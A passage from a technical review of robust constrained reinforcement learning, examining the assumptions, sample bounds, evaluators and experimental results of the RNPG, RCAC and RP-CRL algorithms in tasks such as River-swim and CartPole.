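The theorems also assume that one policy has the lowest SO score from every state, not just on average over the starting states. An ordinary decision problem without constraints always has a policy that is best from every state, but a problem with a cost limit may not have one.

A robot crosses a yard, at an expected cost of 0.3, and reaches a junction where it can take a shortcut with a cost of 1 or a slow road with no cost. The limit on expected total undiscounted cost is 0.5. A robot that starts in the yard has 0.2 of that limit left at the junction, so it should take the shortcut 20 per cent of the time. One that starts at the junction should take it 50 per cent of the time. No single rule for the junction is best for both starting points. The same conflict arises in SO when λ is large.

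*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example of this, in which the best action probabilities depend on how likely the agent is to start in each state. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats the best achievable value as a function of the starting distribution and measures how far a given policy falls short of it. In *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) discuss a 1996 example by Haviv in which the best policy from the starting state is no longer the best at a state it reaches later. They resolve the problem by changing the constraint along the way, which for the robot means a limit of 0.2 at the junction. Ganguly and colleagues' theorems instead assume that b is the same from every state.

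Even this assumption is not quite strong enough for the step that relies on it. According to the proof, whichever term is larger for the current policy at the start, say cost, is also at least as high as π̂'s from every later state. But the assumption only compares scores, and at a later state the current policy may have a lower cost than π̂ and a worse score because of its objective.

"Best" in these theorems also means best among policies without memory. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, proved that in robust constrained problems a policy that uses past costs or rewards can do strictly better than every policy that depends only on the current state. They add the remaining budget to the state because the right action near the end of a run may depend on it.

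### An accurate worst-case evaluator

At every update, RNPG needs the policy's worst-case objective and worst-case cost. Ganguly and colleagues assume a procedure that supplies both, and write that an accuracy of ε is enough. For common uncertainty sets, reaching that accuracy takes on the order of 1/ε² samples per update. Satheesh and colleagues therefore put the total at 1/ε⁴ samples if the margin is known and 1/ε⁶ if it is not.

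The second figure looks too low. In the proof, the evaluator's error adds directly to the error in the score, which has to be below ε/λ. With λ = 2H/ε, the evaluator must be accurate to order ε², which takes about ε⁻⁴ samples per update and ε⁻⁸ in total. If it is accurate only to ε, multiplying its error by λ gives a vacuous bound of 2H on the objective error.

The experiments used an approximate evaluator that penalises the environment's deviation from the simulator, instead of finding the worst environment within a fixed KL distance. It multiplies each transition probability by exp(V/C), where V is the expected future cost from the next state and C is the penalty coefficient, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The river-swimming task uses C = 0.1, so if one next state's expected future cost is 1 higher than another's, its probability is multiplied by a factor about 22,000 times as large.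 A fixed C corresponds to a KL distance that varies with the policy and the state, so setting C does not define a fixed set of environments to protect against.

Ganguly and Ghosh acknowledge that the earlier work requires exact worst-case evaluation at each iteration and does not bound the number of samples. Their own algorithm, Robust Constrained Value Iteration (RCVI), works backwards from the last step and solves a small linear program for each state and remaining budget. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is proportional to S|A|/ε² times the fifth power of the episode length. With high probability, its worst-case expected total then misses the required level by at most ε. Its reward is at most ε below that of any policy that meets the requirement on every possible run. RCVI does not use the SO formula, so these results do not fill the gap in RNPG's guarantee.

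### The settings used in practice

Ganguly and colleagues used γ = 0.99, λ = 50 and no margin in their tests with small state spaces. With these values, the tight bound allows a violation of up to 2 and the stated bound allows up to 4. Theorem 4.1 requires λ to be at least 2H, which is 200 here, whatever the margin, so its guarantee of no violation does not apply to these tests.

One of the environments, Garnet, does not satisfy the scaling assumption behind H/λ. Garnet is a benchmark of randomly generated decision problems, and the version used here draws rewards around means between 0 and 10. The objective can therefore be about ten times as large as the theory allows, which raises the tight bound to roughly 20.

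The number of updates used in the experiments is even further from the theory. The river-swimming task has six states and two actions. With ε = 1, ξ = 1 and the smallest possible β, 0.99, the bound in the appendix requires about 12 trillion updates for this task. The formula in Theorem 4.1, with its constant set to 1, gives about 400 million. The experiments used 1,000. These are worst-case bounds, so training can succeed with far fewer updates, but the theorems do not explain why 1,000 were enough.

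For CartPole, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used λ = 25. If γ is 0.99, the bound H/λ is 4, twice their peak limit of 2. The sharper bound, J0(π*)/λ, can be much smaller. If the objective is 1 − r and a feasible policy never drops the pole, J0(π*) is close to zero, so the exact SO solution can exceed the limit only slightly.

These results apply to finite problems in which each state has its own adjustable action probabilities. With a neural network, changing the policy in one state also changes it in others, and training may settle far from the lowest score. Ganguly et al. and Mukhopadhyay et al. both leave convergence in this setting for future work. The bound of H/λ still applies to the exact solution over all policies, but nobody has shown that training finds a policy close to that solution.

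The implementation for peak cost also departs from the formula. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues define the cost term as a maximum over all states the policy can reach in any environment in the set. Their algorithm takes the maximum of a network's estimates over only the states in the latest batch of runs. A dangerous state that the batch misses therefore has no effect on which term the algorithm improves.

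The theorems also do not cover environments outside the uncertainty set, where the same policy can have a higher cost. For policies with memory, the worst case also depends on whether the environment can change during a run. Ganguly and Ghosh construct a policy that exactly meets its requirement when the environment is fixed in advance, but fails when the environment can respond to what has happened so far. For policies without memory, the two worst cases are the same.

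### An average limit and a limit on every run

A policy that provably satisfies Jc ≤ b may still exceed b in many runs. For cumulative cost, this is because a CMDP limits an average. The peak value that SO constrains is also an average when the agent chooses its actions at random, so the constraint is less strict than the word "peak" suggests.

The best feasible policy in the two-action problem meets the limit of 0.4, even though 80 per cent of its runs include a cost of 0.5. The peak recursion takes the maximum separately for each action and then averages over the actions, so the runs that exit at once, with a peak of zero, lower the average to 0.4.

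Mukhopadhyay and colleagues start from a stricter requirement, which bans every reachable state with a cost above b. In this example, it would rule out staying, so the agent would have to exit at once and would earn 4 instead of 25.7. The difference between the requirements can also matter in the CartPole experiments, because the policy there draws its force at random from a bell curve.

A limit on the average cost also limits the share of runs with a high cost. By Markov's inequality, if a non-negative cost averages at most b, at most b/k of runs have a cost of k or more. For an average peak of 0.4 and a cost of 0.5, the bound is 80 per cent, which the policy above reaches. A designer who wants at most 1 run in 100 to reach a cost of 0.5 could set the limit on the average peak to 0.005. In this problem, the agent would then have to exit at least 99 per cent of the time.

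Ganguly and Ghosh show what a policy must do to keep a cumulative quantity within a limit on every run. They work with a useful total that must reach a minimum, but the same reasoning applies to a cost that must stay below a maximum. They track the remaining budget and work backwards from the end of the run to determine which actions are allowed. An action is allowed only if, whatever state the environment produces next, at least one allowed action remains, and so on until the run ends within budget. They prove that a policy meets the requirement on every possible run exactly when it gives zero probability to forbidden actions. Mixing a forbidden action with an allowed one can bring the average within the limit, but whenever the agent draws the forbidden action, some continuation of that run breaks the limit.

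A policy restricted to allowed actions has no violations in any environment in the uncertainty set, provided the designer knows which next states are possible, and sampling may miss a rare one. The restriction can also lower the reward. In one example, the restricted policy earns 0, while a policy that only has to meet the requirement on average earns 1/2. If the uncertainty set is based on total variation distance, the environment may send the agent to any state at any step, including states the simulator never visits, and there may be no policy that keeps every run within the limit.

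## How is the method trained, and how well has it done?

Before each update, an SO algorithm must determine which of the two terms is larger for the current policy. It can calculate both terms directly when a problem has only a few states, but in a problem like CartPole it has to estimate them with neural networks. Most of the practical weaknesses arise in this estimation.

### Updates for small problems

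Ganguly and colleagues designed RNPG, their natural policy gradient algorithm, for problems small enough to store every action probability in a table. It starts with a policy that gives all actions the same probability, and each update has three steps:

1. Evaluate J0 and each constrained cost, each in the environment from the uncertainty set that is worst for it.
2. Find the largest of J0/λ and the excesses Jc − b.
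3. Adjust the action probabilities in every state to lower that one term.

For the third step, let Q(s,a) be the selected term's value after action a in state s, divided by λ if the term is the objective. The new probabilities minimise the average of Q plus a penalty, KL(π‖π_t)/α, for moving away from the current policy π_t. A larger step size α allows larger changes. The solution is

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s) · exp(−α Q(s,a)),

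where ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to sum to 1.

In the two-action problem with λ = 100 and α = 1, suppose the exit probability p starts at 0.05. The cost term is larger, and its Q is 0.5 for staying and 0 for exiting, so one update raises p to 0.080 and a second to 0.125. The objective term is now larger, and its Q is 9.5 for exiting and 5.0 for staying. RNPG divides both values by 100, so the next update lowers p only to 0.120. About four more updates bring p down to the SO solution, 0.10.

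Robust Projected Policy Gradient (RPPG) is a variant that penalises the squared distance between the old and new probabilities. It subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the probabilities, then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities. If one of two actions has a probability of 0.02 and the step subtracts 0.05, RPPG sets the probability to zero, whereas an exponent of −0.05 in RNPG would lower it only to 0.019. The gradient also depends on how often the policy visits each state, so RPPG hardly changes behaviour in rarely visited states, while RNPG's rule uses only Q. Ganguly and colleagues attribute RPPG's weaker results to the squared distance, which does not reliably keep a new policy close to the old one.

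### Finding the worst environment

Both algorithms need worst-case values at every update. For an uncertainty set based on KL divergence, the evaluator does not have to search through environments one by one. For each state and action, the most harmful distribution over next states has the form

p(s′) ∝ p₀(s′) · exp(V(s′)/θ),

where p₀ is the simulator's distribution and V(s′) the expected future cost from s′. The number θ comes from a one-dimensional minimisation, which makes the divergence from p₀ equal to the permitted radius. The evaluator uses this distribution to update the value of each action, repeats the calculation until the values settle, and then works out how often the policy visits each state in the resulting environment.

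Suppose an action leads with probability 0.1 to a state with a future cost of 10, and otherwise to a state with no future cost, so the expected future cost is 1. With a KL radius of 0.05, the worst distribution has θ ≈ 11.7 and raises the probability of the costly state to about 0.207, which roughly doubles the expected cost.

In the experiments, the fixed penalty coefficient C replaced θ, and in Garnet it was set to 0.05. Putting that value into the example gives an exponent of 10/0.05 = 200, which sends the agent to the costly state almost every time. The expected cost becomes 10, and the KL divergence is 2.3 instead of 0.05. Ganguly and colleagues use the same symbol for the radius and the coefficient, although a smaller radius permits only milder changes and a smaller coefficient permits harsher ones. A reader who mistakes the listed values of 0.02 to 0.1 for radii would therefore badly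 misjudge how much protection the evaluator requires.

### Two neural versions

Robust Constrained Actor Critic (RCAC), also by Ganguly and colleagues, extends the method to continuous states. An actor network chooses actions, and two critic networks estimate the objective (J0) and the constrained cost (Jc). At each update, RCAC compares J0/λ with Jc − b, using the critics' estimates at the starting state. It trains the critic for the larger term on new data, then uses that critic to improve the actor. A second version takes natural gradient steps.

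Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call their algorithm for peak cost RP-CRL. It also has an actor and two critics, but it compares the critics' estimates over a whole batch of runs. For the objective, it averages V_r(s)/λ over all states in the batch, where V_r is the reward critic's estimate of the discounted negative reward. For cost, it takes the maximum of V_c(s) − b, where V_c is the cost critic's estimate of the peak cost from state s on. If the average is higher than the maximum, RP-CRL trains the reward critic and improves reward. Otherwise it trains the cost critic and reduces cost. In both cases the actor takes a PPO-style clipped step.

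RP-CRL uses separate critics to calculate the reward and cost advantages. For reward, it uses generalised advantage estimation, which adds up prediction errors over many steps. This suits discounted reward, which is itself a sum. Peak cost is not a sum, so RP-CRL calculates the cost advantage from the prediction error of a single step. The cost advantage therefore depends heavily on the critic's prediction for the next state, and an inaccurate prediction directly affects the policy update.

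RP-CRL also smooths the maximum in the peak recursion. It replaces max{x, y} with log(eˣ + eʸ), which has no kink but is always higher. If x and y are both 0, the result is 0.69. The recursion repeats this overestimate at every step, so with γ = 0.99 and no rescaling inside the exponentials, the value of a run without any cost settles at about 3.4, well over the CartPole limit of 2. Using τ · log(e^(x/τ) + e^(y/τ)) instead scales the error in proportion to the temperature τ, so τ = 0.1 gives about 0.34. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not state a temperature, so the size of the error in their experiments is unknown, though overestimating the cost at least makes the agent more cautious.

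### A penalty in place of the worst environment

Both neural versions add the term ρ‖w‖ to the critic's training target instead of searching for the worst environment. Here ‖w‖ is the length of a vector of critic weights, and ρ is the size of the uncertainty set. The idea comes from Zhou and colleagues' 2023 work on robust reinforcement learning.

The term has a short derivation for a linear critic, which computes V(s) as a constant plus a weighted sum of features, such as the cart's position and speed, with weights w. The uncertainty set uses an integral probability metric, which defines the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in the average of any function from a chosen family. Let the family contain every weighted sum of the features whose weight vector has a length of at most 1. Apart from its constant, which is the same under any distribution, V is ‖w‖ times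 a member of this family. A distribution within distance ρ of the simulator's can therefore change the average of V by at most ρ‖w‖, and the worst one changes it by exactly that much. With weights of 3 and 4, ‖w‖ is 5, so ρ = 0.02 adds 0.1 to the expected future cost.

"Exactly" is correct only if a distribution this bad exists. If the simulator already sends the agent to the most dangerous state, no environment can make the outcome worse, but the critic's target still rises by ρ‖w‖.

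In a neural critic, the features are the outputs of the last hidden layer, and ‖w‖ covers only the final layer's weights. The features change during training, so the set of environments changes with them. Their scale is also arbitrary, since doubling all the features and halving the final weights leaves every prediction unchanged but halves the penalty. Two critics that make the same predictions can therefore give different amounts of protection, so the penalty is a heuristic. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not report the values of ρ they used.

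For peak cost, the term is too large even with a linear critic. The worst environment changes only the next state's value, so ρ‖w‖ belongs inside the maximum, as in max{c, E[V] + ρ‖w‖}, but RP-CRL adds it outside. If the present cost is 2, the expected future peak is 1 and ρ‖w‖ is 0.5, the correct worst-case peak at γ = 1 is 2, while RP-CRL's target is 2.5. The excess accumulates over steps. If every step has the same cost, the estimate settles at that cost plus H·ρ‖w‖. With γ = 0.99, a term of 0.01 adds 1 to the estimated peak.

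The penalty also affects the policy less directly than its origin suggests, because it is the same for every state and action. In the cumulative case, once a linear critic has settled, the penalty raises all values by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged, so a policy update from given data has the same direction as it would without the penalty. The penalty does change the comparison between the two terms, since a higher cost estimate makes the algorithm turn to cost earlier. Lowering the limit b would have nearly the same effect. Varying the environment during training, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also do, has a different effect because it changes the data.

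### How the selection can go wrong

A maximum over thousands of states is more sensitive to errors in individual estimates than an average is. Suppose a batch has 2,000 states, the true peak-cost value is 1 in all of them, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest estimate will typically be about 2.03, so with a limit of 2, RP-CRL would use the update to reduce a danger that does not exist. Neighbouring states usually have similar errors, which weakens the effect, but one badly estimated state can still determine the whole update. A high percentile, or an average over the worst few states, would be steadier but could miss a real danger.

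Training only the selected critic causes the opposite error. If the objective is non-negative, as the SO formula requires, its term should never fall below zero. As long as the cost critic predicts a peak under the limit in every state, the cost term is negative, so RP-CRL selects the objective and does not train the cost critic, whose predictions go out of date as the policy changes. If the cost critic overestimates cost, the algorithm selects and trains it, which corrects the error, but an underestimate can persist because it keeps the cost critic from being selected.

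In the extreme case, a new cost critic that predicts roughly zero everywhere would never start learning, however often the cart crashed. RCAC has the same weakness. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give RP-CRL a warm start of 300 episodes in CartPole, which may be what prevents the problem, but they do not explain what happens during those episodes. Training both critics on every batch would be a simple remedy, since each run records both rewards and costs.

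The reverse problem occurs when an implementation negates positive rewards without shifting them. The algorithm can then keep selecting cost, so the reward critic goes out of date. Neither Ganguly and colleagues nor Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state how they shift positive rewards, although both maximise them in their experiments. The RNPG code is public, so readers can check what it does, but the papers alone are not enough to reproduce the results.

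Some of the printed formulas also appear to have sign errors. RP-CRL defines V_r as negative reward but adds the positive reward in the critic's update. It also gives the same clipped objective for reward and cost, although minimising a cost requires max instead of min. RCAC's pseudocode updates the critic by gradient ascent on its prediction error, which would make its predictions worse. These are probably mistakes in the write-up, since agents trained this way would hardly have learned anything.

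### Tests in four small environments

Ganguly and colleagues compared RNPG and RPPG with EPIRC-PGS, the epigraph method. Their tasks included River-swim and Garnet, which both appeared above. Their version of Garnet has 15 states and 20 actions, and its constraint requires a second reward to total at least 90.

The other two tasks take place on 4 × 4 grids where the agent often moves in a direction other than the one it chose. In the modified Frozen-lake, the agent heads for a goal in the far corner. An obstacle costs 1 and a frozen square 0.3, and the obstacles change position between episodes. In the garbage collection task, a robot moves around a city in which 40 per cent of the blocks are hazardous at any time and cost 1 to enter.

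The table gives reward first, then the constrained quantity, with violations in bold. EPIRC-PGS's results are those for γ = 0.99.

| Task | Limit | RNPG | RPPG | EPIRC-PGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River-swim | at most 42.5 | 102.1 / 42.2 | 120.3 / **43.1** | 121.2 / **48.1** |
| Garnet | at least 90 | 208.1 / 98.7 | 102.6 / 96.5 | 100.6 / 108.3 |
| Frozen-lake | at most 52.5 | 109.2 / 39.2 | 61.4 / **53.1** | 60.3 / **57.7** |
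| Garbage collection | at most 52.5 | 172.2 / 22.1 | 161.2 / 49.2 | 142.5 / **55.6** |

RNPG was the only method that met all four limits. It also had the highest reward in every task except River-swim, where the methods with higher rewards exceeded the limit. EPIRC-PGS did somewhat better with other discount factors. It met the Frozen-lake limit with γ = 0.995 and the garbage collection limit with γ = 0.9, but it exceeded the River-swim limit with all three discount factors.

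These costs are calculated for the worst model in the assumed uncertainty set, not measured by running the trained policies in a separate, changed environment. Two methods with the same reported cost may not have been evaluated under equally harsh conditions, because the same C can correspond to different distances from the simulator.

Whether RNPG meets the cost limit in River-swim depends on which of two stated limits is right. RNPG's cost of 42.2 is just within the 42.5 given in the results table, but the list of settings gives 42, which would put RNPG over the limit as well. The stated limits also differ for Frozen-lake and garbage collection, where the lists of settings give 55 and 60. Under those limits, RPPG would meet the constraint in Frozen-lake and EPIRC-PGS would meet it in garbage collection, although Ganguly and colleagues describe EPIRC-PGS as violating it.

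River-swim is also the most informative of these tasks, because its reward and cost clearly conflict. In the two grid tasks, the goal square has a reward of 1 per step and a cost of 0 or 0.01, so an agent that reaches it and stays there gets high reward at low cost. This explains how RNPG could earn more reward than its rivals in garbage collection at less than half their cost. The other methods learned the task less well, rather than giving up safety for reward. The hazards move, but the state records only the agent's position, so no policy can steer around a particular hazard.

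RNPG's large lead in Garnet is better evidence for its update rule than for the SO formula. RPPG minimises the same formula with the squared-distance penalty that EPIRC-PGS also uses, and RPPG and EPIRC-PGS earned almost the same reward, about half of RNPG's. The comparison is inexact because the listed settings for Garnet give λ = 15 for RPPG and 50 for RNPG. Still, across the four tasks, RNPG's advantage over RPPG is often as large as its advantage over EPIRC-PGS. In River-swim, RPPG exceeds the limit by only 0.6, which need not be a failure of training, since the formula allows an excess of up to 2 when λ = 50.

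The reported rewards do not fit the stated set-up. With a reward of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, but RNPG's totals in River-swim, Frozen-lake and garbage collection are all higher. For EPIRC-PGS with γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10, but the reported River-swim reward is 127.2. The rewards must have been scaled or added up differently. The totals therefore can't be compared with the theoretical bounds, though they can still be used to rank the methods if all were scored the same way. The results table also gives no spread between runs, which matters most in River-swim, where a difference of 0.3 decides whether RNPG passes.

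Ganguly and colleagues varied λ only in River-swim, where raising it lowered both reward and cost. They nevertheless conclude that λ needs little tuning, since a value of 50 worked for RNPG in all four tasks. This suggests that 50 is a reasonable starting point for problems on this scale, but it doesn't show that the choice of λ is harmless in general, because RNPG ended close to its cost limit only in River-swim.

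### Run times

SO's clearest advantage over the epigraph method is speed. The table shows average run times in seconds on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

| Task | RNPG | RPPG | EPIRC-PGS, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River-swim | 49 | 81 | 191 | 229 | 301 |
| Garnet | 78 | 83 | 390 | 516 | 653 |
| Frozen-lake | 160 | 162 | 454 | 561 | 620 |
| Garbage collection | 177 | 175 | 345 | 400 | 490 |

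The settings list γ = 0.99 for RNPG, so the fairest comparison is with EPIRC-PGS at the same value. RNPG was 4.7 times as fast in River-swim, 6.6 times in Garnet, 3.5 times in Frozen-lake and 2.3 times in garbage collection. In the first version of the paper, Ganguly and colleagues claimed a speed-up of at least four times for small γ and at least six times for large γ, but the results on the two grid tasks do not support this. In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, they mention only a reduction in computation time.

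They attribute the time saved to RNPG not needing a binary search. But EPIRC-PGS makes ten guesses with 100 updates each, and the total of 1,000 matches the number of updates in RNPG's learning curves. If the run times refer to the same experiments, each EPIRC-PGS update must have taken longer, and the number of updates does not explain why. The equal totals also put EPIRC-PGS at a disadvantage in the reward comparison, because each guess was trained for only 100 updates.

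With neural networks, the SO methods were again faster than EPIRC-PGS but not the fastest overall. On CartPole, Ganguly and colleagues measured run times of about 4,300 seconds for a robust version of CRPO, 6,000 for plain RCAC, 7,200 for RCAC with natural gradients and 24,000 for EPIRC-PGS, which did not converge.

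## Where has the method exceeded its limit after the environment changed?

A trained policy is fixed, but its cost depends on the environment in which it runs. *SPiDR* (2025), which studies transferring robot policies from simulation to reality, requires an agent trained only in a simulator to keep its expected cost within the limit in the real environment.

The published results for SO are few and come from one research group. In two of the four small test problems, RPPG's worst-case cost ended 0.6 over the limit. In the CartPole test by Ganguly and colleagues, a policy trained without robustness, which may not have been an SO policy, went 47 per cent over its limit. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that SO trained in an unperturbed simulator stayed within its limit in CartPole but exceeded it on a simulated robot, by an amount shown only in plots.

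### Why a policy on its limit is fragile

When reward and cost conflict, the best feasible policy has a cost equal to the limit. Without a margin, SO produces a policy that slightly exceeds the limit, by J0/λ. Any change in the environment that raises the cost of either policy therefore causes a violation or makes an existing one worse.

A small change in the environment usually changes cost roughly in proportion, so if slightly stronger gravity raises the cost, slightly weaker gravity lowers it. A designer whose simulator is slightly wrong in an unknown direction therefore has about an even chance of breaking the limit. A violation is more likely if the policy is so closely tuned to the simulator that a change in either direction raises its cost.

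The more the two environments differ, the more the cost can change. A common measure of the difference is the total variation distance (TV), here between distributions over next states instead of actions. It is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If an action leads to a dangerous state 10 per cent of the time in the simulator and 15 per cent in reality, and otherwise to the same safe state, TV is 0.05.

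Suppose TV is the largest such distance over all states and actions, and no step costs more than c_max. Then for any fixed policy,

|Jc(real) − Jc(simulator)| ≤ γ · TV · c_max / (1−γ)².

This result is called the simulation lemma. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a version of it by following a run in the real environment. At each step, the simulator's forecast of future cost is off because it averages over the wrong next states. The forecast lies between 0 and c_max/(1−γ), so moving a share TV of the probability changes its average by at most TV · c_max/(1−γ). The discounted sum of these errors over the run gives the other factor of 1/(1−γ).

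The lemma often overestimates the shift. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) traces this to the assumption that fresh probability can go astray at every step, until more than all of it has done so. In fact, a run that has already left its simulated course cannot leave it again. Counting each run only once gives a sharper bound:

γ · TV · c_max / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−TV))).

The table compares the two for γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, where the discounted cost can never exceed 100.

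| TV | Simulation lemma | Sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The cost can rise as far as the sharper bound allows. For example, a delivery robot might never get stuck in the simulator, but in the real building each step might have a 1 per cent chance of jamming it in a doorway, where it stays for the rest of the run at a cost of 1 per step. Its expected discounted cost would rise from 0 to 49.7.

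Most changes do far less damage, but even a small increase in cost can push a policy over its limit if it is already close. In the river-swimming task, with the transition probabilities and costs that Ganguly and colleagues list, suppose a swimmer heads right 76 per cent of the time on every island and starts from a position typical of that policy. Its expected cost is about 42.0, just inside the limit of 42.5. If a stronger current raises the chance of moving one island to the right by 0.01, a swimmer heading right advances with probability 0.31 instead of 0.30, and the expected cost rises to about 43.5, which is over the limit. The sharper bound would have allowed an increase of about 45, thirty times the actual one.

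Total variation (TV) distance is a poor measure of environment change for tasks like CartPole. The cart and pole move deterministically, so under slightly stronger gravity, the same push from a tilted position leads to a slightly different state. The two next-state distributions therefore do not overlap, so TV equals 1 however small the change in gravity, and the bound permits almost any cost.

A bound based on distance handles such changes better. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) has one for a policy that adapts to a numerical description of its environment, which the agent estimates from a small amount of real data. In the notation used here, the bound is

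Jc(real) ≤ b + L · e,

where e is the expected error in the description and L limits how fast the cost can change as the description changes. The right-hand side starts at b, with no reserve to absorb the error. L can also be very large when a small difference decides between safety and failure. In the CartPole version of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, a cart near the end of the track has a cost of about 2.4, and losing control there raises it to 10.

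Peak cost moves less than cumulative cost because it does not add up over steps. Applying the same reasoning to the peak recursion gives a largest shift of

γ · TV · c_max / (1−γ(1−TV)),

which lacks the extra factor 1/(1−γ). This can still be a lot. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 10 for dropping the pole, an added 1 per cent chance of a fall at each step raises the peak value from 0 to about 5, against a limit of 2.

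### An exit that fails half the time

The two-action problem shows both the size of a violation and the price of preventing it. Suppose that the faulty door from the earlier example always works in the simulator but jams on half of all attempts in reality. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did not study this variant. The figures below are a separate calculation from their definition of peak cost, which gives a peak value of

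0.5(1−p)/(1−0.45p)

for an agent that tries to exit with probability p.

| Policy | p | Reward in simulator | Peak in simulator | Peak with faulty door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO, λ = 100 | 0.100 | 40.0 | **0.450** | **0.471** |
| SO, λ = 1,000 | 0.187 | 27.1 | **0.407** | **0.444** |
| Best feasible in simulator | 0.200 | 25.7 | 0.400 | **0.440** |
| SO, λ = 1,000, margin 0.01 | 0.206 | 25.1 | 0.397 | **0.438** |
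| Safe with faulty door | 0.3125 | 17.7 | 0.344 | 0.400 |

The cost of the best feasible policy rises from exactly the limit of 0.4 to 10 per cent above it. The share of runs that include a cost of 0.5 rises from 80 to 89 per cent. A larger λ would not have prevented this, since it only brings the SO solution closer to the best feasible policy. The margin of 0.01 corrects for the excess built into the formula and leaves little room for anything else. It would keep the policy within the limit only if the door jammed on at most about 4 per cent of attempts.

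To stay within the limit with the faulty door, the agent has to try to exit at least 31.25 per cent of the time. If the door turns out to work, this precaution reduces the agent's reward by almost a third, from 25.7 to 17.7.

With the faulty door, the policy with p = 0.2 earns a reward of 37.9, more than it did in the simulator, because it spends longer inside. An operator who watched only the reward would miss the violation and conclude that the transfer had gone well.

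### CartPole with noise added to the state

Ganguly and colleagues tested their neural algorithms on the standard CartPole task, adding random noise to the state after each action and limiting the total cost of an episode to 200. They compared two versions of RCAC, their actor-critic method for SO, with three other algorithms. The last column divides the cost by the number of steps survived, which equals the reward because each step earns one point. Bold marks a violation of the cost limit.

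| Algorithm | Reward (at most 500) | Cost (limit 200) | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained actor-critic, not robust | 495.2 | **294.6** | 0.59 |
| RCAC | 494.8 | 177.8 | 0.36 |
| RCAC with natural gradient | 495.0 | 198.0 | 0.40 |
| Robust CRPO | 488.1 | **213.5** | 0.44 |
| EPIRC-PGS | 114.8 | 53.8 | 0.47 |

During training, all the algorithms except EPIRC-PGS had similar rewards and costs. Under the test noise, the non-robust policy kept the pole up as well as the others, but its cost exceeded the limit by almost 95, the largest published figure for a violation in this line of work.

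It is unclear whether this test counts against SO, because Ganguly and colleagues call the baseline a constrained actor-critic but do not state which objective it minimises. If the baseline uses the SO formula, it differs from RCAC only in robustness, and the test is direct evidence that SO can fail badly after the environment changes. If it uses another method, such as a Lagrange multiplier, it also differs in its objective, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

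The description of the noise is also inconsistent. The set-up adds a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.1, but the account of the test gives a range of 0 to 0.04. Ganguly and colleagues trained the robust algorithms for a deviation of 0.04, so the test stayed within that deviation if the smaller range is right, but went well beyond it if the larger one is.

In either case the noise is never negative, so it pushes the system in one direction. If it applies to all four components of the state, as the formula suggests, the smaller version moves the cart an average of 0.02 units to the right per step, or 10 units over a full episode if nothing corrects it. The track ends 2.4 units from the centre. The same noise tilts the pole by an average of 1.1 degrees per step. A controller trained with this push can learn to compensate for it, but one trained without it may settle to the right of the centre.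 If the cost grows with distance from the centre, this would explain why the non-robust policy had a high cost even though it balanced the pole almost perfectly. The appendix reporting the test does not define the cost, so this is a guess. A push to the left, or one that changed direction between episodes, would have tested whether the robust policies had learned anything more general than how to counter a push to the right.

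EPIRC-PGS has the lowest cost in the table only because its episodes ended early, when it dropped the pole after about 115 steps on average. At the same cost per step, an episode of 495 steps would have cost about 232. Total cost per episode can make an agent look safe because it failed quickly, which is why Mukhopadhyay and colleagues penalise early failure.

RCAC stayed 22 below the limit, and the natural-gradient version stayed 2 below it. Ganguly and colleagues give no spread between runs for these averages, so the smaller margin could easily be due to chance. Robust CRPO exceeded the limit by 7 per cent despite its robust training. This is some evidence for SO, but it comes from a single task, and a difference of this size could depend on tuning.

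The list of common settings gives γ = 0.99 for every environment, so RCAC's average cost of 0.36 per step would give a discounted cost of about 36. If the cost critic estimated discounted cost and RCAC compared that estimate with the limit of 200, the cost term would be far below zero and the algorithm would never select it. Unless the critics used undiscounted totals or a rescaled limit, the constraint played no part in training, and the differences in the table have some other cause.

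### CartPole with altered gravity

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed gravity instead of adding noise to the state. They trained a primal-dual agent and an SO agent under normal gravity (9.8 m/s²) and compared them with RP-CRL, which is SO trained in a perturbed simulator. To train RP-CRL, they added a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² to normal gravity. For the test, they raised the standard deviation to 2 m/s². The limit on peak cost was 2.

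RP-CRL had a peak cost of zero in the test, which means that the cart never left the safe zone and the pole never fell early. The SO agent trained under normal gravity stayed below the limit, while the primal-dual agent exceeded it and earned less reward. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state RP-CRL's peak cost in the text. For the other two agents, they state only whether the cost exceeded the limit and show by how much it differed in a plot.

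In CartPole, SO stayed within its limit without any preparation for the change in gravity, so the robust version's advantage there is that it stayed further below the limit. The primal-dual agent's failure has little to do with gravity, because its peak cost already exceeded the limit during training in the unaltered environment. Its result is evidence that a peak limit is hard to learn with a multiplier.

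CartPole is also an easy test of a limit on the cart's position, because reward and limit hardly conflict. An agent that balances the pole near the centre earns the full reward at zero cost, so a good policy has a slack of 2. The test therefore barely measures how fragile a policy is when its cost is at the limit. The noise test has the same weakness, since the non-robust agent incurred 117 more cost than RCAC but earned only 0.4 points more reward.

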